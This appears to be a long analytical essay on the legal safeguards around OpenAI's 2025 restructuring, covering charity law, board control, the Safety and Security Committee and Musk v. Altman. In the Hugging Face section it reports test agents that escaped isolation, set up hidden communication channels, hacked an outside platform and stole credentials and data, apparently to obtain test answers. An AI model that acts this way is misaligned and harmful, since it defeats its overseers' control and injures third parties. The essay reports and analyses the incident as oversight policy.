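The directors of an ordinary company can switch from selling books to renting out computers if they think it will be profitable. A charity's directors have less freedom, because money given for a charitable purpose has to serve that purpose. They can amend the certificate of incorporation to adopt a new purpose, but the charity's existing assets generally have to keep serving the old one. A court can redirect those assets, but usually only if the old purpose has become impossible or impractical.

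A charity may sell property or give up a business if the price is fair and the deal helps it pursue its purpose. Delaware's attorney general could enforce these rules against OpenAI's nonprofit because it is incorporated there. California's attorney general could do so under the state's Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act, which also covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California.

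The leading Delaware case is *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a dispute over who controlled a family's charitable foundation and how it had dealt with its shares. The Delaware Supreme Court held that a charity's directors have a special duty to advance its goals and protect its assets, and that anything posing "a palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals is beyond the charity's legal powers. But the court also said that judges should not second-guess the wisdom of a charity's ordinary decisions any more than they would a business's, so directors have a lot of discretion over how to pursue those goals.

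In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), a nonprofit that had run a hospital in Los Angeles leased it to another operator and planned to spend much of the rent on clinics for poor people. The clinics were charitable, but the California Court of Appeal held that the nonprofit existed to run a hospital and could not abandon that work to run clinics instead.

### From the first plan to the October 2025 agreements

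OpenAI's first restructuring plan, published in December 2024, looked a lot like the hospital's. A new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would hold shares in it and hire staff for charitable work in "sectors such as health care, education, and science".

Not for Private Gain, the open letter of April 2025, argued that this would fail the *Oberly* test. Its signatories considered control of a leading AI company more useful to OpenAI's purpose than any sum of money, whereas a charity that sells a building can do the same good with the money. They also pointed out that Altman had told Congress in 2023 that the structure kept OpenAI focused on its mission, and that OpenAI had never explained why it saw the same safeguards as obstacles by 2024.

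OpenAI had a better defence than the hospital did, because its certificate committed it to an outcome, that AGI benefits all of humanity, rather than to an activity such as running a laboratory. Its directors could have argued that a nonprofit controlling a company too poor to compete would have little influence over AGI, and that a very rich nonprofit could do more. A Delaware court might have deferred to that judgement. The defence was weakest on the nonprofit's planned work, since grants for health care and education would have had little effect on how anyone builds AGI.

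No court had to decide, because OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. Delaware had begun its review in October 2024 and had hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to help. It then negotiated for several months over the priority of the safety mission, the nonprofit's control, and whether the nonprofit was getting a fair deal in money and in access to OpenAI's technology.

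California signed its memorandum with the nonprofit on 27 October, and Delaware issued a "Statement of No Objection" the next day, when the restructuring closed. California Attorney General Rob Bonta said the concessions would ensure that "charitable assets are used for their intended purpose" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

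Neither attorney general formally approved the restructuring. The California Attorney General's Office (2025) agreed not to object on condition that OpenAI had left out no material fact, and it reserved all its rights. The nonprofit is the only OpenAI entity party to the memorandum, although most of the promises concern the PBC. If the PBC breaks one, the nonprofit has to use its control to make it comply.

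### Control through Class N stock

The OpenAI Foundation holds all of the PBC's Class N stock. While it does, it alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them. Under paragraph 7 of the California memorandum, the PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines;
- amend the article of its certificate of incorporation that states its mission;
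- sell itself or its material assets;
- issue more Class N shares;
- create other stock that can vote on directors, apart from certain ordinary shares, such as those it issues to buy another company;
- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder.

This list makes it hard for investors to dilute the Foundation's control without its consent. The Foundation can still consent, and its board can decide to give up the Class N stock altogether. The attorneys general have a role at that point. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a material reduction in the Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The notice must include all material facts, and the state can hire experts to review it at the Foundation's expense. The memorandum does not let the attorney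 general veto the change, but 21 days is enough time to ask a court to stop it.

Both the Foundation and the PBC's stockholders can remove directors, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). Stockholders need a two-thirds vote and can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The coalition worries that they could remove directors for taking the mission too seriously.

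For now the vote would be very hard to win. At the closing the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. If each share has one vote and the Foundation opposes the removal, holders of about 90% of the other shares would have to support it, so Microsoft's opposition would then be enough to block it. If new share issues cut the Foundation's stake to 15%, the required support would fall to about 78% of the other shares. Even if stockholders removed a director for halting a profitable model, the Foundation would choose the replacement and could appoint someone with the same views.

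### The mission-only rule and the Safety and Security Committee

The PBC's directors normally balance several interests, but on safety and security they must consider only the mission. This rule also applies to members of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee.

The committee can oversee safety practices in the development and deployment of models. It can also halt a release that meets OpenAI's risk thresholds. This power matters because OpenAI wrote the thresholds itself, and they may be too loose or miss a danger that nobody thought to measure.

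OpenAI has not published the two documents that define these powers more precisely: a September 2024 resolution of the nonprofit's board, and a contract between the Foundation and the PBC that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. Outsiders therefore can't tell exactly what counts as a safety issue. Releasing a model surely does, but a military contract or a campaign against an AI safety law might not. Not For Private Gain expressed regret that the mission-only rule did not explicitly cover lobbying.

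The approval right also depends on a contract between two organisations whose boards are mostly the same people. The organisations could agree to weaken it, but they would have to send California's attorney general any material amendment promptly and notify him in advance of any material change to the committee's authority.

The memorandum also requires the PBC to supply, free of charge, the staff, technology and services that the Foundation reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what that includes, the Foundation's board decides. The PBC should therefore be unable to deny the committee staff by refusing to pay for them.

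### Before and after

| Safeguard | 2019 to October 2025 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit caps | Investors' returns had a limit, and the nonprofit owned everything above it | No caps; the Foundation held 26% of the shares at closing, plus a warrant for more |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern, and outside Microsoft's licences | No separate right; the Foundation has only its general powers over directors and safety |
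| Duty to the mission | Came ahead of profit in every decision | The only consideration on safety and security; one of several elsewhere |
| Power to appoint directors | The nonprofit's board controlled the for-profit arm's management | The Foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors; it or two-thirds of stockholders can remove them |

The change in the first row may have made the Foundation richer or much poorer, depending on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose, using invented figures, that the caps allowed investors to receive $1 trillion in total. I ignore the warrant and the nonprofit's small earlier shareholding, which press reports put at about 2%. If OpenAI returned $500 billion to its owners, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps and would now receive $130 billion. If OpenAI returned $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion under the caps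 and would now receive $1.3 trillion. The old arrangement would pay the nonprofit more than the new one if total returns exceeded about 1.35 times the caps.

So the Foundation is better off than under the profit caps if OpenAI becomes an ordinary successful company, and worse off if AGI produces the enormous profits the caps were designed for. The warrant would make up some of that loss. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation will receive "significant additional equity" if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at the closing, so a tenfold rise would value it at roughly $5 trillion, or more if it issues new shares. The number of extra shares the Foundation would receive is not public.

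Not For Private Gain objected that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed over caution. The concern is reasonable, although a reckless release that damaged the company would also reduce its share price in 15 years. The mission-only rule should also help. Because the Foundation is a stockholder, the committee should not consider the warrant's potential value when deciding a safety question.

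### Is the committee's discretion weaker than the old power over AGI?

Under the old structure, the nonprofit's board would have gained the right to govern AGI once it arrived. The committee instead has a discretionary power that it can use at any time.

The nonprofit's old power was much wider. If OpenAI had built an AGI that passed every safety test, the nonprofit could have refused to sell it, offered cheap access to people who could not otherwise afford it, or transferred it to a government body. The April 2025 letter mentioned the last two possibilities. The committee would now have no grounds to do any of this, because the system would be safe. The Foundation could replace the PBC's directors, but the new directors would still have to weigh the stockholders' returns before giving away the company's most valuable product.

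Discretion is also harder to supervise. A trigger lets outsiders ask whether the event has happened and, if so, why the board has not acted. If a committee never uses a general power, it may be because its members are satisfied with what they have seen or because they are not looking. Courts tend to defer to directors in either case, unless there is evidence of bad faith or serious neglect.

But the old power had a serious weakness, because a board that feared a dispute with Microsoft could have put off declaring AGI indefinitely. Holding back one model for a month is a much smaller step, and the committee can do it without first defining AGI. It can also act on dangers that arise before AGI.

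The legal footing is also firmer in some ways. The reservation of AGI appeared in OpenAI's public statements, in Altman's testimony, and in private agreements that the companies could rewrite. The committee's powers are part of a signed agreement with a state attorney general that neither side can end alone. Not For Private Gain expected that this might even lead to more supervision in practice, because the memorandum requires members of a committee of the Foundation's board to be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior PBC staff every quarter.

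The committee is probably better than the trigger it replaced at stopping a dangerous model, provided it learns of the danger in time. But it cannot replace the trigger as a way to decide who should own and profit from AGI. Not For Private Gain accepted that nonprofit governance of AGI would have been difficult to reconcile with OpenAI's plans to list its shares, but still called the removal of that governance "a poignant loss".

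### Two delayed releases

The committee has used its power at least twice. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review. He said OpenAI had not pushed back.

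This is the best public evidence that the committee does more than approve whatever OpenAI sends it. But Not For Private Gain noted in September 2026 that the public does not know when or why the committee made the two requests, so they may have come before the restructuring, when the committee already existed. OpenAI's acceptance of a request to wait also does not show what it would do if the committee refused permission for an important product.

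The absence of any pushback may mean that OpenAI's managers respect the committee's authority, or that the committee has asked only for delays that mattered little to them. A record of which models the committee delayed, and for how long, would help settle this.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents ran on experimental models with strong hacking abilities, which OpenAI was measuring. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to obtain the answers to the test.

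OpenAI had several warnings. Its researchers later disclosed that agents meant to be isolated from one another had been using an improvised message board since 12 May. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI's repair of the server also erased the message board, and the company resumed the cyber evaluations on 7 July. The agents soon found another way to communicate.

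The attack came the following weekend and lasted about two and a half days. About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, carrying out more than 17,000 actions. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole internal credentials and copied private code. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's research systems. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI normally uses software to monitor its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it acknowledged that these monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". OpenAI learned that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

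The incident exposed a gap in the October 2025 safeguards. OpenAI has to ask the committee before it releases a new model, which gives the committee a natural moment to step in, but these models had not reached that point. The committee's authority also covers development, but nobody has to seek its agreement during a test that runs for weeks inside the company. Unless a staff member tells the committee that something is wrong, it has no reason to use its power. Not For Private Gain found no public information on whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes.

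The mission-only rule has a similar problem because it applies to directors and committee members, while employees working on the evaluation seem to have made the decisions that mattered on 27 June and 7 July. An employee who wants to keep a test on schedule may never think about stockholders, but the effect is the same as putting commercial speed ahead of safety. The rule can help only if the directors turn it into instructions that staff must follow.

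OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation of the incident. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes the company's safety determinations as "overseen by" the committee. The same post covers the pauses in OpenAI's training and its decision to hold back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The phrase "overseen by" does not specify whether the committee made those decisions or reviewed them afterwards.

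### The attorney general's response

In September 2026, less than a year after clearing the restructuring, Bonta opened an investigation into the incident, and he subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September. A coalition from other states, including Pennsylvania's attorney general, had already demanded answers from the company in August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

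On 16 November Bonta sued both the Foundation and the PBC in the San Francisco Superior Court, which also hears disputes over the memorandum. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes protections from its models while it experiments with them. According to Xinhua, it also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents, but had told the public about only 27.

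OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that all the major AI developers have found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Anthropic has disclosed similar incidents, which supports his point about the industry. But OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, had promised the state that its directors would put safety ahead of profit, and Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its precautions.

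The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance but lists no claim for breach of the memorandum, perhaps because that would be harder to prove. To show that directors broke the mission-only rule, Bonta would need evidence of what they considered, whereas he can compare OpenAI's public statements with its incident records. The penalty for unfair competition is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be only $400,000. Courts can count violations in other ways, but a binding order on how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than the penalties.

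### Who does the overseeing

Even a well-informed committee would need staff, because its members are part-time directors and the PBC has thousands of employees. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC, although it had hired people to make grants. As of September, the Foundation also had no chief executive.

This looks more like the Foundation's own choice than an obstacle created by the PBC, since the Foundation's board decides what resources the Foundation needs. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, which the Foundation does not need to do itself. Still, "grantmaking organization" is an odd description of a nonprofit whose committee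 can overrule the PBC on safety.

The overlap between the two boards makes the problem worse. At the restructuring, the Foundation had eight directors, and all except Kolter also joined the PBC's board. Directors who sit on both boards have to encourage the company's growth in one role and restrain it in the other. The memorandum requires them to attend annual training on the difference between the two roles.

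In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY to both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. In September the OpenAI Foundation chose Paul Christiano as the second director required to serve only on its own board. He led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human intentions until 2021 and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He joined the Safety and Security Committee and became a non-voting observer on the PBC's board.

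Christiano is a more independent choice than critics might have expected. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) quotes him as saying there is a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control over AI in the very near term. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He also has the technical knowledge to question what OpenAI's researchers tell the committee.

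His appointment clearly satisfies the Delaware commitment, which requires two directors who sit only on the Foundation's board. California's version refers to "at least one current NFP director" (a director of the nonprofit), and OpenAI's website said that a second director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board. Both phrases suggest that someone already on both boards would leave the PBC's. OpenAI appointed a new person instead, so if no one else has left, the number of directors who sit on both boards has risen from seven to nine.

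## Who can go to court when a mission commitment is broken?

The OpenAI Foundation is the obvious party to sue OpenAI Group for neglecting its mission. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would have to authorise a lawsuit over their own decisions. Anyone else would have to show standing, and the rules on standing favour people who hold an office, gave money, own shares or signed a contract. The people a mission commitment is meant to protect usually belong to none of these groups.

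### Attorneys general and directors

Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. A charitable trust is a duty to use property for the charitable purpose it was given for. Attorneys general are still the main enforcers across the United States. They don't need a personal stake in the dispute, and they can demand documents before they sue.

However, nobody can make an attorney general act. Elon Musk asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to join his federal lawsuit against OpenAI as a plaintiff. When Bonta did not respond, Musk named him as a defendant, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, also asked Bonta for "relator" status, which lets a private person sue with the attorney general's permission.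 Bonta had not answered that request either by March 2025.

Since the restructuring in October 2025, California has sued OpenAI once, over the Hugging Face incident. That case concerns unsafe testing and misleading statements, not whether OpenAI abandoned its charitable purpose. Delaware's attorney general does not appear to have sued.

A nonprofit's directors can also go to court. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), the California Supreme Court let a minority of a college's trustees sue over a plan to change its purpose. The court saw practical problems in relying on the attorney general alone, and noted that trustees are few and are responsible for running the charity. California law also lets directors, officers and members sue over self-dealing, meaning a transaction in which a director has a material financial interest, if the attorney general is a party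 to the case.

Only people who hold the position when they sue have this right. Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018 and Zilis left in March 2023, so the judge in Musk's case, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, dismissed their self-dealing claim. California's Supreme Court held in *Turner v. Victoria* (2023) that a director who has already sued can continue after losing their seat. But a dissenting director whom the board removes before they sue probably loses the right to do so. Three of the four directors who fired Sam Altman in November 2023 left the board within weeks.

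Delaware is stricter, since its Supreme Court held in *Schoon v. Smith* (2008) that being a director does not by itself entitle someone to sue on a company's behalf. OpenAI's early bylaws may have avoided this problem by making the directors members too. Today, the most likely plaintiffs on the Foundation's board are Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, because neither is a director of OpenAI Group.

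### Donors

Donors traditionally had no right to enforce a charitable gift. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Trusts* (1959), a summary of the law that judges often follow, denied standing to the settlor, the person who creates a trust. The third edition expressly gave settlors standing in 2012.

A California court had already let a donor sue in *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), rejecting the argument that only the attorney general could. The donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery, on terms that would move the money to another medical school if UCLA did not meet the conditions of the gift. UCLA accepted the money but, according to the donor, did not appoint a qualified person.

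In her January 2026 ruling (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*), Gonzalez Rogers applied the newer rule to Musk and held that he had standing both as the settlor of the alleged trust and because he had a special interest in its performance. OpenAI had argued that California never adopted the third edition's change, but she found that California courts regularly follow the third edition and saw no reason to require them to adopt it one provision at a time.

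OpenAI also argued that Musk had given up any interest in the money because he had not paid OpenAI directly. He gave first through YC.org, which collected donations for OpenAI until OpenAI had its own tax exemption, and then through donor-advised funds. Donors to these funds get an immediate tax deduction but no longer own the money and can only advise the fund on which charity should receive it. Gonzalez Rogers decided that this did not remove Musk's standing, because the funds had followed his advice. The opposite rule would have made many charitable trusts much harder to enforce.

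This is the most useful part of the case for other donors, but it is one trial judge's reading of California law, and other courts do not have to follow it. A donor must also show that they gave for a specific purpose, because a gift for a charity's general purposes does not create a trust. Few people who donate through a website could prove a specific purpose.

### Stockholders of a public benefit corporation

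Under Delaware law, stockholders who sue over a public benefit corporation's balancing duty must together own at least 2% of its shares on the day they sue. At a valuation of $800 billion, 2% of OpenAI is worth $16 billion. The Foundation and Microsoft could each sue alone, and Amazon, which paid $50 billion for its shares, probably could too. Most employees with shares would have to find many others to join them. If OpenAI listed at the same valuation, the minimum would fall to $2 million, which a modest pension fund or a wealthy campaigner could meet.

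A stockholder who owns enough shares still faces other hurdles. Before suing on the company's behalf, the stockholder must normally ask the board to act, or show that the directors could not judge the request fairly. The court then applies a lenient test to the directors' balancing decisions. Damages from directors are hard to recover because Delaware law does not treat an honest failure to balance as disloyalty unless the certificate of incorporation says otherwise. A successful plaintiff would be more likely to get a court order than damages.

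Most stockholders also have financial reasons to put returns first, and those who thought OpenAI was spending too much on its mission could sue over that instead. A few investors do buy shares to influence a company's conduct, but they would struggle to reach the 2% threshold before OpenAI went public.

OpenAI Group's rule that directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues may be easier to enforce. The 2% minimum applies to suits over the balancing duty, and the safety and security rule prohibits balancing. A stockholder below 2% could therefore argue that the minimum does not apply, though this is untested.

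### Contract partners, employees and the public

The parties to a contract can sue to enforce it, and so can outsiders whom the parties meant to benefit. Courts rarely treat the general public as an intended beneficiary, even when the government signed the contract. A citizen who believes a promise in California's agreement with the Foundation has been broken would therefore probably have to ask the attorney general to enforce it.

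Commercial partners have standing but often want the opposite of what the mission requires. Microsoft could have sued under the AGI clause to keep its access to OpenAI's technology, not to make OpenAI withhold it. Partners may also have reasons not to enforce a mission commitment. In their agreements with Microsoft, OpenAI's nonprofit and for-profit arms both stated that they would not be breaching any obligation to a third party. If a court had found that the agreements broke a charitable trust, that statement would have been false, and Microsoft might have had a claim against OpenAI.

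Employees generally cannot sue their employer for abandoning its mission. They can sue over their own contracts or over retaliation, and California's law on advanced AI developers, in force since January 2026, protects certain staff who report serious safety risks. But winning such a case protects the whistleblower's job and does not enforce the mission. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the court in Musk's case to accept a brief supporting him. They could offer information and arguments, but they could not have appealed because they were not parties.

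Members of the public are in the weakest position. Federal courts require a plaintiff to show a concrete personal injury, and in *Holt* the California Supreme Court worried that the public would burden charities with "harassing litigation". People can sue if an AI system injures them or someone steals their data, but they could bring the same claim against a company with no mission.

There are good reasons not to let the public sue. OpenAI's stated beneficiary is all of humanity, and people disagree about what benefits humanity. If anyone could sue, OpenAI could face one lawsuit for releasing a model too early and another for withholding it. The usual solution is to have one public official choose which cases to bring, but that leaves the beneficiaries without a remedy if the official is busy, disagrees with them or has already agreed not to object to the company's plans.

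### Musk's gifts and his request for an injunction

*Musk v. Altman* tested how far a donor could get in court. One order put Musk's donations to OpenAI at about $38 million, including $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent until September 2020. The March 2025 order put the total at more than $44 million, and neither order explains the difference. Musk filed the case on 5 August 2024, less than two months after withdrawing a state lawsuit in which he had claimed, among other things, that GPT-4 was AGI.

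Elon Musk's complaint against OpenAI grew to 26 claims, including antitrust claims by his AI company, xAI. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers split the case into two phases and put the claims about OpenAI's mission first.

Musk relied mainly on emails and on files that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had kept. In September 2017, during an argument over whether to create a for-profit company, Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others had "made a firm commitment to stay" a nonprofit. Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" That November, after giving Musk similar assurances, Brockman wrote privately that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". A b-corp is a for-profit company with a social purpose.

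The record also contained evidence against Musk. He had proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, which would fund it as a "cash cow". Altman and Brockman testified that he had demanded control and stopped his funding when they refused.

Musk, Zilis and xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that preserves the existing situation until trial. It would have stopped OpenAI from converting to a for-profit and from transferring important assets, among other things. To get a preliminary injunction, a plaintiff normally has to show that they are likely to win, that they will otherwise suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair, that fairness favours the order and that it serves the public interest.

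Gonzalez Rogers refused the injunction on 4 March 2025. Musk and OpenAI had no written contract or gift agreement, only the emails, which she found suggestive but not sufficient. She called his chance of proving a charitable trust a "toss-up". She did agree that using tax-deductible donations to fund a for-profit conversion causes irreparable harm, and thought the public would benefit from an injunction if a trust existed. But Musk had weakened his case in February 2025 by offering to buy all of OpenAI's assets for $97.4 billion.

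At the time, legal experts disagreed about whether donations like Musk's could create a trust. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a professor at Delaware Law School, told Fortune (2025) that without a binding contract a donor cannot control a nonprofit's decision to convert. The judge later ruled more favorably to donors, holding that a gift for a specific purpose can create a trust without a separate contract, and that the purpose can be the same as the charity's own mission.

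The refusal mattered because OpenAI finished restructuring in October 2025, six months before the trial began. Even if Musk had won, the court would have had to decide whether to undo the restructuring after the company had already issued shares to Microsoft, its employees and other investors.

### What Musk knew, and when

In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, arguing that Musk lacked standing, that there was no charitable trust and that his fraud claims were too late. Gonzalez Rogers denied the request in January 2026 because she found real disputes of fact over whether Musk had attached conditions to his gifts and when he should have discovered the alleged wrongs.

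She also let Musk proceed with his main claim against Microsoft, that it had aided a breach of duty. To prove this, he had to show that Microsoft actually knew of the breach. His best evidence was a 2018 email in which Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans and said he could not imagine that they had funded an open project so that it could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

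Three of Musk's claims reached the jury, each with its own deadline. A claim would fail if Musk knew of the wrong, or had good reason to suspect it, before the date in the last column. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* gives these dates, which follow from when Musk sued each defendant.

| Claim | Date of suit | Time limit | Cut-off date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust, against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman | August 2024 | 3 years | August 2021 |
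| Unjust enrichment, against the same defendants | August 2024 | 2 years | August 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting the breach, against Microsoft | November 2024 | 3 years | November 2021 |

OpenAI could point to several earlier events. Altman sent Musk a draft of the for-profit company's terms in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. Musk didn't reply to either, but after the launch he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the new company. In September 2020, eleven months before the earliest cut-off date, Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, and Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

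Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually, and that the breach was not complete, or at least not known to him, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in January 2023. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports his position that this deal removed the caps on investors' profits. He also said that OpenAI had hidden important facts. In 2019, for example, its nonprofit had moved substantially all of its intellectual property and all its employees to the for-profit company, and investors could receive more than $250 billion before the nonprofit got a share. The judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk any of this.

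The terms of Microsoft's investments, which the summary judgment order lists, give Musk's argument only partial support.

| Investment | Amount | Limit on Microsoft's return | Multiple of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising by 20% a year from January 2025 | 6 at first |

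On these figures, the 2023 deal still had a cap, and its starting multiple was no higher than in 2021. The important change was that the cap would rise every year. If the increases compound, the cap doubles about every four years and reaches about $370 billion after ten increases, so it might never have restrained Microsoft. Musk could fairly call this a different kind of bargain, but he had to persuade the jury that he had no reason to suspect OpenAI earlier, and his 2020 post made that difficult.

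### The verdict of May 2026

The trial began in Oakland in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over and sells the Picassos. OpenAI's lawyers argued that the donations came with no conditions, and that Musk sued only after OpenAI had succeeded and he had founded a competitor.

The nine jurors took less than two hours on 18 May to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, according to Michigan Public (2026). The verdict form put the time limit first, and the jurors were to skip the remaining questions if Musk had missed it. Microsoft won on the same ground. When the verdict came, the judge had begun hearing evidence on remedies without the jury, and Musk's expert had been testifying that $134 billion of OpenAI's value came from Musk's donations.

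The jury was only advisory because breach of trust and unjust enrichment are mainly for a judge to decide. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict the same day and said a substantial amount of evidence supported it (The Decoder, 2026). She formally adopted it in an order on 20 May.

Molo called the time limit a "technical" defence, while OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the decision "substantive" and said the jurors had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts". Savitt was right that the jurors must have rejected Musk's account of when he learned what OpenAI was doing. But the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* calls the verdict "a statement about timing, not purpose", and the jurors were never asked whether OpenAI had remained true to its mission.

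So no court has ruled on whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI betrayed its mission, or whether Microsoft knowingly helped. The judgment cannot stop an attorney general or another donor from raising the same questions, because they were not parties to the case.

### The delayed appeal

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. A party usually cannot appeal until the trial court has decided the whole case, and the antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still open. On 19 May, Musk asked Gonzalez Rogers for a separate final judgment on the mission claims. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, which covers events up to 10 August 2026, found that she had not granted one and that Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. Some press reports of an appeal that summer concerned xAI's separate lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing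 trade secrets.

The parties may also settle, which might end the mission claims without an appeal. On 1 July Gonzalez Rogers appointed a mediator to help them resolve all remaining disputes, including any without a final judgment.

If Musk appeals, the jury's speed and unanimity may not help OpenAI much. Northwestern law professor Shari Diamond says in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court. The appeals court would review the judge's own findings and would overturn those about what Musk knew only for clear error. Musk would have a better chance if he could frame the dispute as a legal question, such as whether the time limit for suing over a charitable trust can start running before the breach is complete. OpenAI could respond by challenging the ruling that donors have standing to sue.

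### Claims that expire before the milestone

Time limits are a particular problem for promises about AGI because a company may change its structure many years before it reaches the milestone. For example, the commitments OpenAI made when it restructured on 28 October 2025 leave out the nonprofit's old right to govern AGI. If a donor could prove that they had given money specifically to secure that right, the three-year limit that applied to Musk would give them until October 2028 to sue. If OpenAI built AGI in 2030, it would argue that the donor should have sued over the restructuring.

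But an early lawsuit is also hard to win. In 2027 the donor would be complaining about control of a technology that might not exist yet, and OpenAI could argue that the Foundation still controlled the company and nobody had suffered harm. Musk had both problems. In March 2025 he had too little evidence to stop the restructuring, and in May 2026 the jury found that he had sued years too late.

Gradual change makes this worse, because each step may look too small to justify an expensive lawsuit. OpenAI added a capped-profit company in 2019, licensed a model exclusively in 2020, took more money from Microsoft in 2021 and 2023, and removed the caps in 2025. A donor who tolerated the early steps could lose the right to object to the result. Disclosure also helps the company in court. When Altman sent Musk the draft terms in 2018, he kept a major donor informed but also created evidence that Musk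 knew about them.

A plaintiff might argue that each step was a new breach with its own deadline. California courts accept this argument for some repeated wrongs. In *Aryeh v. Canon Business Solutions* (2013), the state's Supreme Court let a customer who alleged repeated overcharging for copies sue over the recent charges, even though the deadline had passed for the early ones. The argument is weaker if a court sees a single decision to become a for-profit business and treats the later steps as its consequences. Even if the argument succeeded, the plaintiff could recover only for the recent steps.

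Strict deadlines have a reasonable defence here. By August 2024, investors had put billions of dollars into OpenAI on the understanding that its structure was lawful, and the key conversations were seven years old. Without a strict deadline, a donor would also have an incentive to wait until the company was valuable before suing.

A contractual trigger largely avoids this problem. If a contract requires OpenAI to withhold AGI from a partner, OpenAI can't break that promise until it has AGI, so the time limit for suing starts at the milestone. The parties can still delete the trigger before then, as OpenAI and Microsoft did, and an outsider would have no right to object.

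The attorney general has more time to sue than a donor, because California allows ten years for a suit to enforce a charitable trust. If a court treated the 2019 transfer of the nonprofit's technology and staff as a breach, Bonta or his successor would have until 2029 to sue over it, and until 2035 to sue over the October 2025 restructuring. But the office agreed not to object to that restructuring, so to challenge it now, the office would probably have to show that OpenAI had withheld important facts or broken its promises.

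## Can control of the board pass to a trust when a milestone is reached?

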